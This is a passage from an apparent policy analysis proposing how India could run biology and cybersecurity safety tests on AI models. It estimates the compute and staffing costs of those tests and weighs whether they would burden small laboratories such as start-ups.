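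CERT-In would be the natural choice for cyber tests, because it already tests models in isolated environments and could keep sensitive material in India. Until the IndiaAI Safety Institute has staff, the IT ministry could pay SecureBio or a similar group to run the biology tests and ask CERT-In to do the rest. A panellist at the February summit argued that a single authority in Delhi could not oversee all biological AI. Dividing the work this way would partly address that concern, if one official were responsible for acting on the results.

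### Would this burden small laboratories?

Indian start-ups have much less money than the companies they compete with, and even a light test takes time from people who could be improving the model. Defenders of an exemption can fairly say that a requirement designed for OpenAI would be absurd for a company with a two-billion-parameter model.

The computing costs of steps one and two are too small to be a serious burden. Eight GPUs running continuously for three weeks would cost about ₹2.6 lakh (₹260,000) at the IndiaAI Mission's price of ₹65 an hour. CAISI's hacking test would cost a similar amount. Under its budget for each puzzle, all 285 puzzles would cost at most about $2,000 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices, assuming the usual discount for text the model has already processed.

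Staff would cost more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI security agents, leaves servers and analysts' time out of its reported costs, and other published figures often omit them too. If four specialists worked full-time for three weeks at ₹5 lakh a month each, they would add about ₹14 lakh, for a total of roughly ₹17 lakh.

For Sarvam, ₹17 lakh of testing would equal less than 0.2% of the ₹98.68 crore subsidy it was awarded. The IndiaAI Mission could also pay for the tests itself. Testing one model from each of the 12 teams it chose would cost about ₹2 crore, or about 0.1% of the ₹1,971 crore that Financial Express lists for foundation models.

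Most small models would need far less testing. One engineer could put a two-billion-parameter model through step one in about a day, and testing would almost certainly end there unless the developer had trained the model for biology or cybersecurity. A government repository had 331 AI models by July 2026, according to Financial Express. Giving each of them a three-week test, one after another, would take 19 years, so some quick first check is necessary.

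The objection is much stronger for steps three and four. A million dollars for retraining would be about 1.5% of the estimated cost of training Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, but could exceed a small laboratory's entire budget. Few small laboratories are likely to build a model that needs those steps. If one did, the government should pay for most of the testing, since the public would get most of the benefit.

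Finding qualified people may also be harder than finding money. India would need biologists who understand weapons risks and security specialists who can test AI agents, and start-ups can't each hire their own. A shared team could test the models in turn and promise to finish steps one and two within three weeks, so that developers could plan their releases.
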